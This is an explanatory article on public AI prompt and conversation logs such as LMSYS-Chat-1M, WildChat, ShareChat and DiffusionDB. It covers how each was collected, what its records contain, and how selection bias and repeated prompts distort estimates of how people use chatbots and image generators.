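# What public prompt and conversation logs show about how people use AI

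## What the logs are and why researchers use them

A prompt log records what people asked an AI system to do and, in most cases, what the system produced. Companies that run chatbots or image generators accumulate these logs, but very few let outsiders read them, so research groups have collected and released their own since 2022. A public log is one that outside researchers can download or request.

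Three of the best-known logs cover image generation and chat. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million different prompts and the 14 million images generated from them, collected from the public chat server of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that visitors to the researchers' free website had with 25 chat models between April and August 2023. For WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has recorded conversations with ChatGPT models through a free chatbot page since April 2023, with the users' agreement.

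### One record, field by field

A prompt is the text a user sends to an AI system. A turn is one user message and the system's reply, and a conversation is a series of turns in one session. A chat log usually holds one record per conversation.

Take an invented case. A tenant asks a chatbot for an email to the landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot writes one. The tenant then asks for a firmer version that mentions the two small children in the flat, and gets it. That is one conversation of two turns, and its record might look like this:

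| Field | Invented value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID | c-48213 | An arbitrary label for the record |
| Model | chat-model-A | The AI system that replied |
| Time | 11 March 2024, 19:42 | When the conversation began |
| Text | Two prompts, two replies | Everything the user and the system wrote |
| Language | English | A program's guess from the text |
| Country | Ireland | A guess from the network address |
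| Hashed IP address | 9f3c71a1 | The network address in scrambled form |
| Moderation flag | No | A program's verdict on whether the text is harmful |

Logs differ in what they record. Those that Zheng and colleagues released include an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and a moderation tag. WildChat adds a timestamp, a hashed IP address and a rough location. DiffusionDB has an image file instead of a text reply, along with the settings that produced the image, a scrambled username and separate scores for how likely the prompt and the image are to be unsafe.

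Several of these fields are guesses by software. The moderation flag, for example, comes from a classifier, a model that assigns each prompt or conversation to a category. The flagged rate is the share of records that such a classifier marks as harmful or disallowed. In LMSYS-Chat-1M it is about 5% of conversations, but Zheng and colleagues read samples by hand, found many harmful conversations that the classifier had missed, and expected the true share to be higher.

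The hashed IP address needs similar caution because it is only a rough stand-in for a person. Hashing always turns the same address into the same scrambled string, so researchers can see that two conversations came from one address without learning the address itself. But a family may share one address, and one person may use several, such as at home and at the library. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of story-writing in WildChat, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) tried to correct for people using several addresses by joining addresses in the same region that sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

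Nothing in the boiler record gives the tenant's age or job, or tells whether the email ever went out.

### Why companies keep their own traffic private

Outsiders could settle many arguments about how people use AI if they had access to production traffic, the conversations people have with a company's deployed product. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant Claude, and names four obstacles to analysing and sharing such data. Users confide personal and business matters to chatbots. Reading transcripts is repetitive and sometimes distressing for staff. Competitors could use the data to learn who a company's users are. People send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

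Privacy and competition are stronger reasons for secrecy than volume or the strain on reviewers, neither of which would stop a company from giving a university a small sample. Volume is a problem for the company's own analysts, and Clio, which can process 100,000 conversations for about $49, largely solves it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition creates pressure against release "even if it would be in the public interest". Zheng and colleagues, writing from outside these companies, also attribute commercial vendors' silence to competitive concerns.

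The privacy reason is serious because deleting names does not make a conversation anonymous. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over several turns, describes conversation logs as "intrinsically difficult to anonymize" because unusual details in the language can identify the writer. Even if the landlord's name is removed from the boiler email, a neighbour may still recognise the writer from a small town, a date and a family with two children. The paper concludes that protecting people requires restricting access and keeping less data. This is a reason against public logs as well as against opening up production traffic.

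Companies release statistics in place of conversations. In the report that introduced its Signals data on ChatGPT use, OpenAI (2026) promises that no message text will leave the company. Software sorts the messages into categories, and OpenAI publishes only the totals. It withholds figures for small groups and adds a measured amount of random noise so that nobody can identify an individual. Even the researchers on such projects may not see the messages. For the earlier study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which drew on about 1.1 million conversations, no member of the team saw what users had written, according to a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard.

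Such figures are current and come from the real product, which no public log can match. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, last updated on 26 October 2026, runs to September 2026. But it covers only the plans that individuals usually manage themselves, leaving out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI warns that it therefore probably understates business and technical use.

Outsiders who have only a company's usage report cannot investigate questions the company did not ask. For example, OpenAI's February report divides ChatGPT conversations into seven broad topics, including "writing" and "self-expression", but outsiders cannot examine the conversations to count how many contain erotic fiction. Gupta and colleagues complain that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although journalists and other researchers have documented plenty of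 it. They acknowledge that the companies may have included it in a larger category.

Outside researchers also cannot check the company's figures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a limit on economic research, because only researchers at the leading AI companies have access to detailed interaction data. Others cannot validate the results or easily run experiments. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which social media researchers had no independent way to cross-check the data that platforms gave them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much the developers of large AI models disclose, lists the use and impact of released models among the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

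European law may give researchers some access to ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, such as risks to elections or public health, and that the duties that come with designation begin in January 2027. It is unclear how much data researchers will get, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and may not cover ordinary chat. Access will also be subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. For now, researchers who want to read real conversations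 have to use a public log or collect new ones.

### What people hope to learn from them

Most researchers who use public logs want to know what people ask AI systems for, how often people misuse these systems, or whether the tests that developers run on their models resemble what people do with them.

To study demand, researchers need to know what share of conversations are about each topic, such as programming or schoolwork. Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts from 100,000 conversations by topic and found that coding and software were the most common. They warned that their results might not match the real distribution of topics, partly because some groups were full of near-identical prompts, probably sent by a script.

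Logs are strong evidence that a kind of misuse happens, since a handful of genuine records is enough to show it. Wang and colleagues, for example, used log records to show that people had used an image generator to make misinformation and pornography of people who had not consented. Estimating how common the misuse is is harder, because the measured rate depends on who is in the log and on how many cases the classifier misses or wrongly flags.

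Researchers are interested in using logs for testing because of a long-standing complaint about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, it might consist of a thousand exam questions with known answers, and a model's score would be the share it gets right. Zheng and colleagues object that most benchmarks cover only one domain, while real requests mix skills. They give the example of a user who wants gravity explained to a ten-year-old, which takes both correct physics and simple language. Tamkin and colleagues add that a benchmark can only catch the problems its designers thought to look for.

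For example, researchers who judge the stories and poems that models write have often used one short instruction, such as a request for a sonnet about family. Gupta and colleagues criticize this practice, including in some of their own earlier work. The WildChat users they studied write long, detailed prompts and return to them, and one revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. A model could do well on the sonnet but badly on the thirtieth revision of a story, and the benchmark score wouldn't show this. How much that matters depends on how many people use chatbots this way.

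### Who ends up in a log

In statistics, a population is the whole group that a claim is about, and a sample is the part that someone has examined. When a researcher writes that a tenth of chatbot use is programming, the population might be all chatbot conversations in a given year, and the sample is the log. Selection bias is the error that arises when the factors that bring a record into the sample are related to what the researcher wants to measure.

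An invented example shows how large the error can get. People hold 1,000,000 conversations with chatbots in a month, and 10% of them are about programming. A university runs a free chatbot site and publishes all the conversations held there. Programmers hear of the site first, so it receives 5% of all programming conversations but only 1% of the rest. The published log then holds 5,000 conversations about programming and 9,000 about other things, which makes programming's share about 36% instead of 10%.

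Every record in that log is genuine and correctly classified. More data would not help. If everybody used the site ten times as much, the log would hold 50,000 and 90,000 conversations, and the share would still be 36%.

If a use's true share of conversations is *p*, and those conversations are *k* times as likely as others to enter the log, then its share of the log is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). For example, if programming makes up 10% of conversations and *k* is 5, its share of the log is 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36%. Anyone who knew *k* could recover the true 10% by reweighting, which here means counting each programming conversation as one fifth of a conversation. But finding *k* requires comparing the log with the full population of conversations, most of which is production traffic that companies keep private.

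Results also depend on whether researchers count conversations or users. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release asked for fiction. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, because a small number of people had asked for a very large number of stories. The higher figure describes conversations in that log and the lower one comes closer to describing its users, but neither describes ChatGPT's users in general.

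The main difficulty with these datasets is that each one records people who used a particular service under particular terms. WildChat's chatbot sits on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and data. It is free, requires no account and lacks the usual limits on use. Gupta and colleagues guess that its visitors are more technical than average, but also that they may be poorer, may live in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or may have come to try out forbidden material. If true, these differences would skew the numbers in different directions. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site that invited people to compare models, and Tamkin and colleagues noticed that people used more of its conversations to test what a model can and will do. The prompts in DiffusionDB come from a public server whose rules banned sexual and violent images.

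The way a log is collected affects whose conversations it contains. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are opt-in logs, whose users agreed to be recorded in return for free access. People who know that researchers are watching may behave better than they would alone. *ShareChat* (2025) raises that concern and instead collects conversations that users had already published as links, making it a shared-link log. But people presumably publish the conversations they think worth showing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 300 people to obtain their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. Those conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. Some of that gap may arise because people try a free demonstration page only once, and some because people willing to donate a whole chat history differ from other users, but the averages alone don't show how much each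 contributes.

The logs also go out of date. In September 2026, *sharetrawl*'s maintainers, who update their collection of shared conversations weekly, noted that the large WildChat release ends in July 2025 and ShareChat ends in October 2025. Neither log therefore includes requests to models released in 2026.

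## Choosing a chat log: how each was collected and what it records

Researchers have obtained chat conversations in four ways: running free websites that offer many models, giving people free ChatGPT access in exchange for recording their conversations, gathering conversations that users had published, and asking users to donate their own histories. The method affects who ends up in the log and which fields each record has. For example, a website's operator can save the time and network address of every request, while someone who copies a published page gets only what the page displays.

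### Free research sites

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where anyone could use 25 models without registering. Visitors could chat with a single model, send one prompt to two anonymous models drawn at random (a "battle"), or choose two models to compare side by side. Zheng and colleagues kept people coming back by regularly publishing a ranking of the models. The ranking probably attracted people who were curious about the models, in addition to those who wanted free help.

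Nearly half of the conversations, 490,712, are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. GPT-4 accounts for only 7,304 and Claude 2 for 2,241. The replies therefore mostly show how small open models from 2023 behaved. Zheng and colleagues think the prompts are valuable by themselves, since researchers can have another model answer them. That works for opening prompts, but a follow-up such as "no, the second one" refers to Vicuna's previous reply and may make no sense after another model's answer.

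Zheng and colleagues counted 210,479 IP addresses, or just under five conversations per address, but the records they published contain no user identifier, so nobody else can tell whether ten conversations came from one visitor or from ten. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of what users do after a chatbot refuses a request, notes that the records have no timestamps either. The records also omit the setting for how randomly the model chose its words, although visitors could change it with a slider.

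The site, now called Arena, has since released newer data. Under its previous name, LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025, each with the user's vote on two models' answers. Each row is one vote, so conversations that ended without a vote are missing. A single visit can fill many rows, because after each vote the site draws two new models and gives them the winning answer as context. The longest visit had 118 votes. About 70% of votes were the first of their visit, and LMArena used only those to calculate the recent shares of topics and languages. The same filter suits other studies of what visitors ask about.

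The French government has run a similar site, compar:IA, since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They argue that the data reflect spontaneous use because visitors get no payment or badges. But schools and universities use the site heavily, and the researchers expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. Students doing an exercise set by a teacher are not really spontaneous users, so the log is good evidence about how people phrase requests in French, but weaker evidence about what French adults do with chatbots at home.

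The French logs record more than LMSYS-Chat-1M does. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the release that runs to 18 May 2026, which has 410,016 conversations and 149,209 votes. It also includes a visitor identifier and, from February 2025, the time each answer took. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a consolidated release with 641,277 rows, but each row is a turn, so that total is not directly comparable with the 410,016 conversations.

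Votes from such sites reflect more than the text of the answers. From March 2026, compar:IA sometimes saved money by replaying a stored answer when a visitor repeated an earlier prompt. The replayed answer appeared almost at once, usually while the other model was still generating its own. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually, but 29% when it was replayed. The records flag replays, so researchers who want votes on the writing alone can remove them.

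All of these logs hold chat. Arena now has an Agent Mode for tasks that go beyond chat, but its 2025 release covers only the text arena, so that release can't show how people use AI agents.

### Free access in exchange for recording

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected WildChat through two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4. The first release covers 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Ai2 states on its dataset page that the service mostly attracted developers and other people connected to IT. It adds that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration.

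Each WildChat record includes the time, the hashed IP address, a rough location (country and state) and the request headers, which are technical details a browser sends with a request. The country field makes national studies possible. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzes 37,845 WildChat conversations recorded as coming from Australia. The same selection isn't possible in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where the only hint of location is the language tag, and English conversations could come from anywhere.

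WildChat's service saved each turn separately, so the researchers had to assemble the conversations afterwards. They could do this because each request to the model contained the whole conversation up to that point. In the boiler example, the tenant's second request would contain the first prompt, the first email and the new instruction, so a program can find the earlier record that ends with that email and join the two. The researchers also compared details such as request headers, which helps to tell apart two strangers who open with the same "hi" and get the same reply. If the program misses a match, one long conversation appears in the log as two shorter ones.

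A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the period to 31 July 2025 and adds newer models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1. The full version has about 4.74 million conversations, and researchers must request access to it. The public version has 3,199,860, because the institute removed about 1.54 million conversations, almost a third of the log, that classifiers had flagged as toxic. A study of erotic fiction or violent language could therefore get very different results from the two versions.

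WildChat-4.8M also shares 758,979 conversations with the first release, and its public version contains about 331,000 duplicates, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Combining the two releases without removing the overlap would therefore count many conversations twice. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 of the conversations probably came from one automated agent.

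WildChat users did not rate the answers, so the log has no direct measure of satisfaction. It records when OpenAI's system created each reply and when WildChat's server received it. Chen and colleagues used those times to show that users were less likely to continue after a slow reply. The service was still running in 2026, and Gupta and colleagues mention a version with GPT-5, so a future release could cover more recent models.

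### Links that users published

ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to publish through a Chrome extension. *ShareChat* counts 94,145 of them, with 3.5 turns on average. A copy on Hugging Face has a conversation ID, a speaker label and the message as web-page code, but no date, country or user identifier, so it can't be used to answer most questions about who used ChatGPT and when. ShareGPT has mattered more as training data. Zheng and colleagues credit it with the creation of Vicuna, which wrote nearly half of the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

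By the time of ShareChat, chatbots had their own share buttons, so collecting shared conversations no longer required an extension. ShareChat searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses in the format each chatbot uses for shared conversations. This produced 142,808 conversations: 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude.

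A conversation entered the log only if its user published it and the link reached the archive. A link posted on a public forum seems much more likely to reach the archive than one sent to a friend. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of people's sharing habits from that of their own sampling, so ChatGPT's 72% share of the log is a poor estimate of its share of all chatbot use.

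Copying published pages has the advantage of preserving features of each product. ShareChat has the sources that Perplexity and Grok cited, and some of the reasoning text that Grok and Claude displayed. But only ChatGPT and Grok conversations have a time for each turn, and only Perplexity's have view counts. Biswas and Lin (2026) left Claude out of *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how users check chatbots' answers, because its records did not fit their method. They also note that the data don't show whether a user clicked on a source.

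### Exports that users donated

The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* obtained their chat histories by using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave them $5 each for their conversations. The dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 and records the time and model for each message. Donors presumably had nearly all of these conversations before they heard of the study, so knowing that researchers would read them can have had little effect on what they wrote.

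The researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded light users. About 61% of the donors are men, and 30% pay for a subscription. Half live in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. These details come from a survey, and WildChat has no comparable data.

However, InVivoGPT is not a public log. The researchers do not share the conversations with anyone and will delete them within three years of the project's end. They have published their code, but others can run it only on conversations collected elsewhere.

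### The logs side by side

| Log | Size | Period | Models | Recorded besides the text | Licence and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | April–August 2023 | 25, nearly half Vicuna-13B | Model, language, moderation result | Custom licence, no redistribution; on request |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023–April 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Time, model, country, state, hashed IP address, headers, language, moderation result | ODC-BY |
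| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 public; about 4.74 million in full | April 2023–July 2025 | OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini and o1 | As above, plus reply times | ODC-BY; full version on request |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations by one count | Undated | ChatGPT | Speaker | Check the individual copy |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023–October 2025 | Five chatbots, 72% ChatGPT | Depends on the chatbot: times, model, sources, reasoning | CC BY-NC 4.0, research only |
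| InVivoGPT | 138,231 conversations | December 2022–January 2026 | ChatGPT | Time, model, donors' survey answers | Not released |
| Arena 140K | About 140,000 conversations | April–July 2025 | Dozens | Vote, visit ID, topic tags | CC BY 4.0 |
| compar:IA | 410,016 conversations | October 2024–May 2026 | More than 100 | Votes, reactions, visitor ID, reply times | Etalab 2.0; open on the French data portal |

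The ODC-BY, CC BY 4.0 (listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page) and French state Etalab 2.0 licences all allow reuse with credit, including commercial reuse. ShareChat's licence excludes commercial use. compar:IA also forbids training models on the replies of its proprietary models and some of its open ones. LMSYS-Chat-1M's ban on redistribution mainly affects people who want to check someone else's work. For instance, Kireyev published labels and scores for the conversations but not their text, which other researchers must request themselves.

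### Matching a log to a question

To study whether users change over time, a researcher needs records that show which conversations came from the same person and in what order. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT show neither. ShareChat has times for ChatGPT and Grok but doesn't link a user's conversations on either. InVivoGPT has both kinds of information, but only its own researchers can use it. That leaves compar:IA and WildChat. compar:IA identifies visitors by a browser cookie, and 50,628 conversations from visitors with no stored cookie share a single identifier.

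Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tried to answer the question with WildChat-4.8M, treating each hashed IP address as a user. To exclude shared networks, they dropped every address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. The remaining 1.8 million addresses had 2.5 million conversations, so most had only one and no later conversation to compare it with. Heavy users are rarer still. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found only 837 addresses in the full release that met the standard for its own donors.

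Hicke and Tomlinson also studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft could follow through logins and cookies. Over six months in 2024, messages across the service became more complex. Individual users changed only about a third as much, and most of the shift came from newcomers who wrote differently from earlier users. A researcher with dates but no user identifiers could easily have concluded that people were learning to write better prompts.

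ShareChat is the best of these logs for studying whether people take different tasks to different chatbots. WildChat and InVivoGPT cover only OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models, but all on one website, and users in a battle did not know which models they were talking to, so they could not have chosen a task to suit them. In ShareChat, requests for information make up 63.3% of the messages to Perplexity and 34.2% of those to ChatGPT. Perplexity is built around web search, so I'd expect its share to be higher, but the size of the difference is uncertain because people may publish different kinds of conversation from each product and the collection periods differ. Evidence about Claude is limited because ShareChat has only 946 conversations with it.

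Kireyev studied whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused and answered prompts would be misleading. Kireyev compared near-identical opening prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user wrote again. For Koala, an open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only about 3 points less likely after adjustment. Of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 points and six showed no clear effect.

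This method depends on prompts that moderation software flags, because models sometimes refuse them. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes such conversations, but the public version of WildChat-4.8M does not, so Kireyev had to use the full version. Shared links would be a poor source, because someone who gives up after a refusal has little reason to publish the conversation.

The hashed addresses in WildChat also let researchers account for repeated conversations by the same user, which the records in LMSYS-Chat-1M do not allow. In a sample of risky WildChat prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again. Kireyev traced this to persistent users who kept retrying what the model had refused. Once the calculation allowed for repeated conversations by the same users, the margin of error grew more than sixfold and the effect was no longer distinguishable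 from zero.

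## Image and video prompts: DiffusionDB and its successors

Several early image and video generators ran on Discord, a chat platform where everyone in a channel can see the others' prompts. Researchers could therefore collect image prompts by copying the channels, whereas the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M teams ran their own services to collect conversations.

### Building DiffusionDB

In August 2022, users could try Stable Diffusion on its official Discord server before the model's public release. They typed a prompt, the number of images they wanted and any settings, and a bot posted the images in the channel. In October, Wang and colleagues exported the messages as web pages and wrote a program that linked each image to its prompt, settings, time and the requester's username. They hashed the usernames before publishing and did not notify the users, who had accepted terms that put their images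 in the public domain.

The program also saved each image's seed, a number that sets the random noise the model starts from. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different image. When a user asked for nine images, the bot could post them as a three-by-three grid, which the program cut into nine files with the same prompt but different seeds. DiffusionDB has one record per image, so that request produces nine records. A smaller version, DiffusionDB-2M, keeps one randomly chosen image from each grid.

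The settings can help explain failures. For example, one user asked for "superman" and got a bowl of soup. The user had left every setting at its default except the one that controls how closely an image follows its prompt, which was set to −1.

### What the prompts contain

Wang and colleagues found that the most common prompt lengths were around 6 to 12 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most prompts were longer than this, with lengths spread over a wide range. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counted words and punctuation marks in the same log and found a median of 26, compared with about two words for a web search. Prompt lengths also peaked at 75 tokens, where Stable Diffusion cut off the rest of the text, so many users were probably writing instructions that the model never received.

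A language detector classified 98.3% of the unique prompts as English, followed by German with about 5,200 prompts and French with 4,600. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on images with English descriptions, and Wang and colleagues found that prompts in other languages were overrepresented among those whose images matched them poorly. Some people may therefore have written in English because it worked better, which makes the log a poor guide to the languages people would prefer to use.

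To find recurring phrases, the researchers used a program that splits each prompt at the commas and extracts names and noun phrases from each part. For example, it splits "draw baby yoda in a loading screen for grand theft auto 5 ..." into four parts. The first part contains two names, "baby yoda" and "grand theft auto 5", and the noun phrase "a loading screen". "Highly detailed" has no noun, so the program keeps it whole. "Digital art" and "concept art" have the same main word, so the program groups them under "art". In total, it extracts six phrases and drops the verb "draw".

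Common phrases in the log include "highly detailed", "intricate" and the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski. Xie and colleagues found "artstation", the name of a website where artists show their work, in 484,898 prompts, more than a fifth of the total. Of the 50 most frequent terms from DiffusionDB and two smaller logs, they classed 25 as describing the image's form, such as "painting" or "cinematic", and nine as describing its subject. Only three, including "beautiful" and "trending", might indicate what the user was trying to achieve. The log is therefore good evidence of the look people asked for, but it provides little evidence of whether they wanted a book cover, a gift or a way to pass an evening.

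Even the evidence about visual style depends on the model. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which reads the prompt, made little use of grammar, so users learned to write lists of keywords. Wang and colleagues warn that comma-separated keywords were less common in prompts for two other generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. A program that splits prompts at commas would also work less well on requests written as ordinary sentences.

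### Evidence of harmful use

Wang and colleagues looked for misuse with a program that recognizes names and with keyword searches. The program found more than 65,000 images whose prompts included "Donald Trump" and more than 48,000 with "Joe Biden". Some prompts portrayed politicians negatively, for example "arrested in handcuffs". The names of female celebrities were also frequent, and some of those prompts were sexual and, the researchers say, could count as nonconsensual pornography. The keyword searches found potential misinformation, such as scientists putting microchips into a vaccine and an invented scene of Russian soldiers after a nuclear war in Ukraine.

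The figures for Trump and Biden count images, not people. A request in DiffusionDB produced about six images on average, so 65,000 images might come from roughly 10,000 requests, and a few persistent users could have made a large share of them. Many of the images were probably harmless. One popular prompt asked for a Lego set of the FBI's raid on Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, which looks more like a joke than an attempt to deceive.

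The sexual prompts and the vaccine prompt are better evidence of misuse, but Wang and colleagues do not estimate how common such prompts were. A keyword search finds only prompts that contain the chosen words, and a prompt doesn't show whether the user posted the image elsewhere. The log also lacks anything that moderators deleted before the October export. Researchers can't rely on a count of high scores from the unsafe-content classifiers either, because when Wang and colleagues checked what these flagged by hand, only about a third was unsafe.

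### A public server with rules and onlookers

Moderators enforced the server's ban on sexual, violent and hateful images, which probably reduced requests for them as well as removing some of the results. People may also have avoided asking for things they didn't want strangers to see, such as a logo for an unannounced business.

Wang and colleagues suspect that people who joined before the public release were AI art enthusiasts who had already used other generators, so their prompts may differ from those of beginners. They did not test how well the log represents even the images on that server.

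Users could also copy each other, but they rarely copied whole prompts. Xie and colleagues found that only 16,950 of the 1.8 million different prompts, or less than 1%, had been used by more than one person. Phrases seem to have spread more easily. By 2022 people commonly added "trending on artstation" or "unreal engine" to a prompt in the hope of a more detailed image, and they kept phrases that seemed to work without knowing why. The frequency of "artstation" therefore mostly reflects a shared trick, and I would not use it to estimate how many people cared about the website.

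### Why repeated attempts inflate the counts

Image generation involves chance, so people often resend the same prompt to see what else comes out. They also change one word and retry. In DiffusionDB, the most frequent one-word changes within a session include "man" to "woman" and "red" to "blue". Xie and colleagues see this as a way to explore possibilities, which has no close equivalent in web search.

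The size of the log depends heavily on the unit of counting:

| Unit | Number in DiffusionDB |
|---|---|
| Images | 14 million |
| Prompts submitted, repeats included | 2,208,019 |
| Different prompts | 1,817,721 |
| Sessions, ended by 30 minutes without a prompt | 161,001 |
| Users | 10,380 |

The median user submitted 62 prompts in the month. One user submitted 19,556, or about 630 a day. The most frequent prompt in the log, which begins "painful pleasures by lynda benglis", appears 1,010 times, all from one person. By contrast, the prompt "cat" appears 174 times, from 69 people.

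A few persistent users can therefore make a subject look far more popular than it is, as with the fiction requests in WildChat. Counting each user once per subject helps, and DiffusionDB's hashed usernames make that possible. Deleting exact repeats doesn't help if these users change a word each time.

Repetition is common in other logs too. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that *Civiverse*, a log that runs from October 2023 to April 2024, has 5,864,047 prompts, of which only 2,747,380 are distinct, so more than half are repeats. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a search of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts for everyday phrases that can make a model reproduce images from its training data. The search found 12,706 prompts with such phrases, of which 3,883 were distinct. Counting the repeats would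 make an estimate of the risk more than three times as high.

The repeats are still useful for studying how people work. But DiffusionDB doesn't record whether a user enlarged an image, which would suggest that they liked it. Without that signal, twenty attempts could mean that the user was failing or that they were enjoying the results. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) therefore collected its own prompts from Midjourney.

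### Video prompts: VidProM

Wang and Yang (2024) applied the same method to video in *VidProM*. They exported ten channels from the official Discord server of Pika, a commercial video generator, covering July 2023 to February 2024. They dropped prompts that came with an uploaded image, because the images were not public. They also dropped prompts without a video, which Pika may have banned or the user may have hidden. After removing duplicates, they had 1,672,243 prompts.

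The dataset also has 6.69 million videos, four for each prompt, but Pika made only one of the four for the user. The researchers generated the other three with open models on their own servers. The dataset includes the time of each prompt but no user identifier, so nobody can tell how many people wrote the prompts or how often they retried.

Wang and Yang say that their video prompts are longer than DiffusionDB's image prompts and describe movement, changes of scene and duration. More than 25,000 of the video prompts have over 100 words, while DiffusionDB has almost none that long. Both groups of users asked for cars, food and cute animals, but image users favoured paintings, while video users more often asked for ordinary human activities such as walking.

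Some of these differences surely come from the medium, since a still image can't show a change of scene. But the comparison can't isolate the medium's effect, because the logs also come from different years, products and communities. Stable Diffusion also ignored everything after 75 tokens, so its users had little reason to write 100 words.

Wang and Yang also removed near-duplicates. They represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and dropped prompts until no two had a similarity score of 0.8 or more. This left 1,038,805 prompts in VidProM and 739,010 in DiffusionDB, so about three fifths of DiffusionDB's "unique" prompts were close variants of others. They conclude that VidProM is more diverse and more representative. The counts are evidence that it is more diverse, but not that it is more representative, because a varied set of prompts can still come from an unusual group of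 people.

Fewer than 0.5% of VidProM's prompts scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for unsafe text. The dataset already excluded prompts that Pika may have banned, so this is weak evidence that few people tried to make harmful videos. *TIP-I2V* adds over 1.70 million prompts that combine text with an uploaded image.

### Image requests inside chat products

Many people now make images in the same chat window they use for other tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7% of messages in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after the release of new image features, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reported a share of 7.8% after the April release of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Both figures overstate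 image generation because OpenAI's category also includes analysing and finding media.

The largest study of these requests comes from Google. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without reading any prompts. Software grouped similar conversations and, as with OpenAI's Signals data, added random noise to the results. The groups cover logos, restaurant menus, floor plans, chemistry diagrams and product photos for online shops, as well as viral trends. Users often edited an existing picture, for instance by changing its background or the colour of a shirt.

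This range of uses is much broader than DiffusionDB suggests, but the study doesn't show how common each use is. The researchers chose five categories and discarded conversations that did not fit. Within recreation, they kept only groups that matched social media trends they already knew about, so someone who privately made a picture of a dragon might not appear.

Their ranking of artists has a similar weakness. Rembrandt, Dalí and Goya come first, and Greg Rutkowski is not in the top 25. But the researchers counted only the 200 artists that people searched for most on Google, so an illustrator known mainly to AI art enthusiasts could be missing for that reason. People still retry prompts after the move to chat. In the ten countries where this was most common, between 16.7% and 21.2% of conversations included another attempt with the same or nearly the same prompt.

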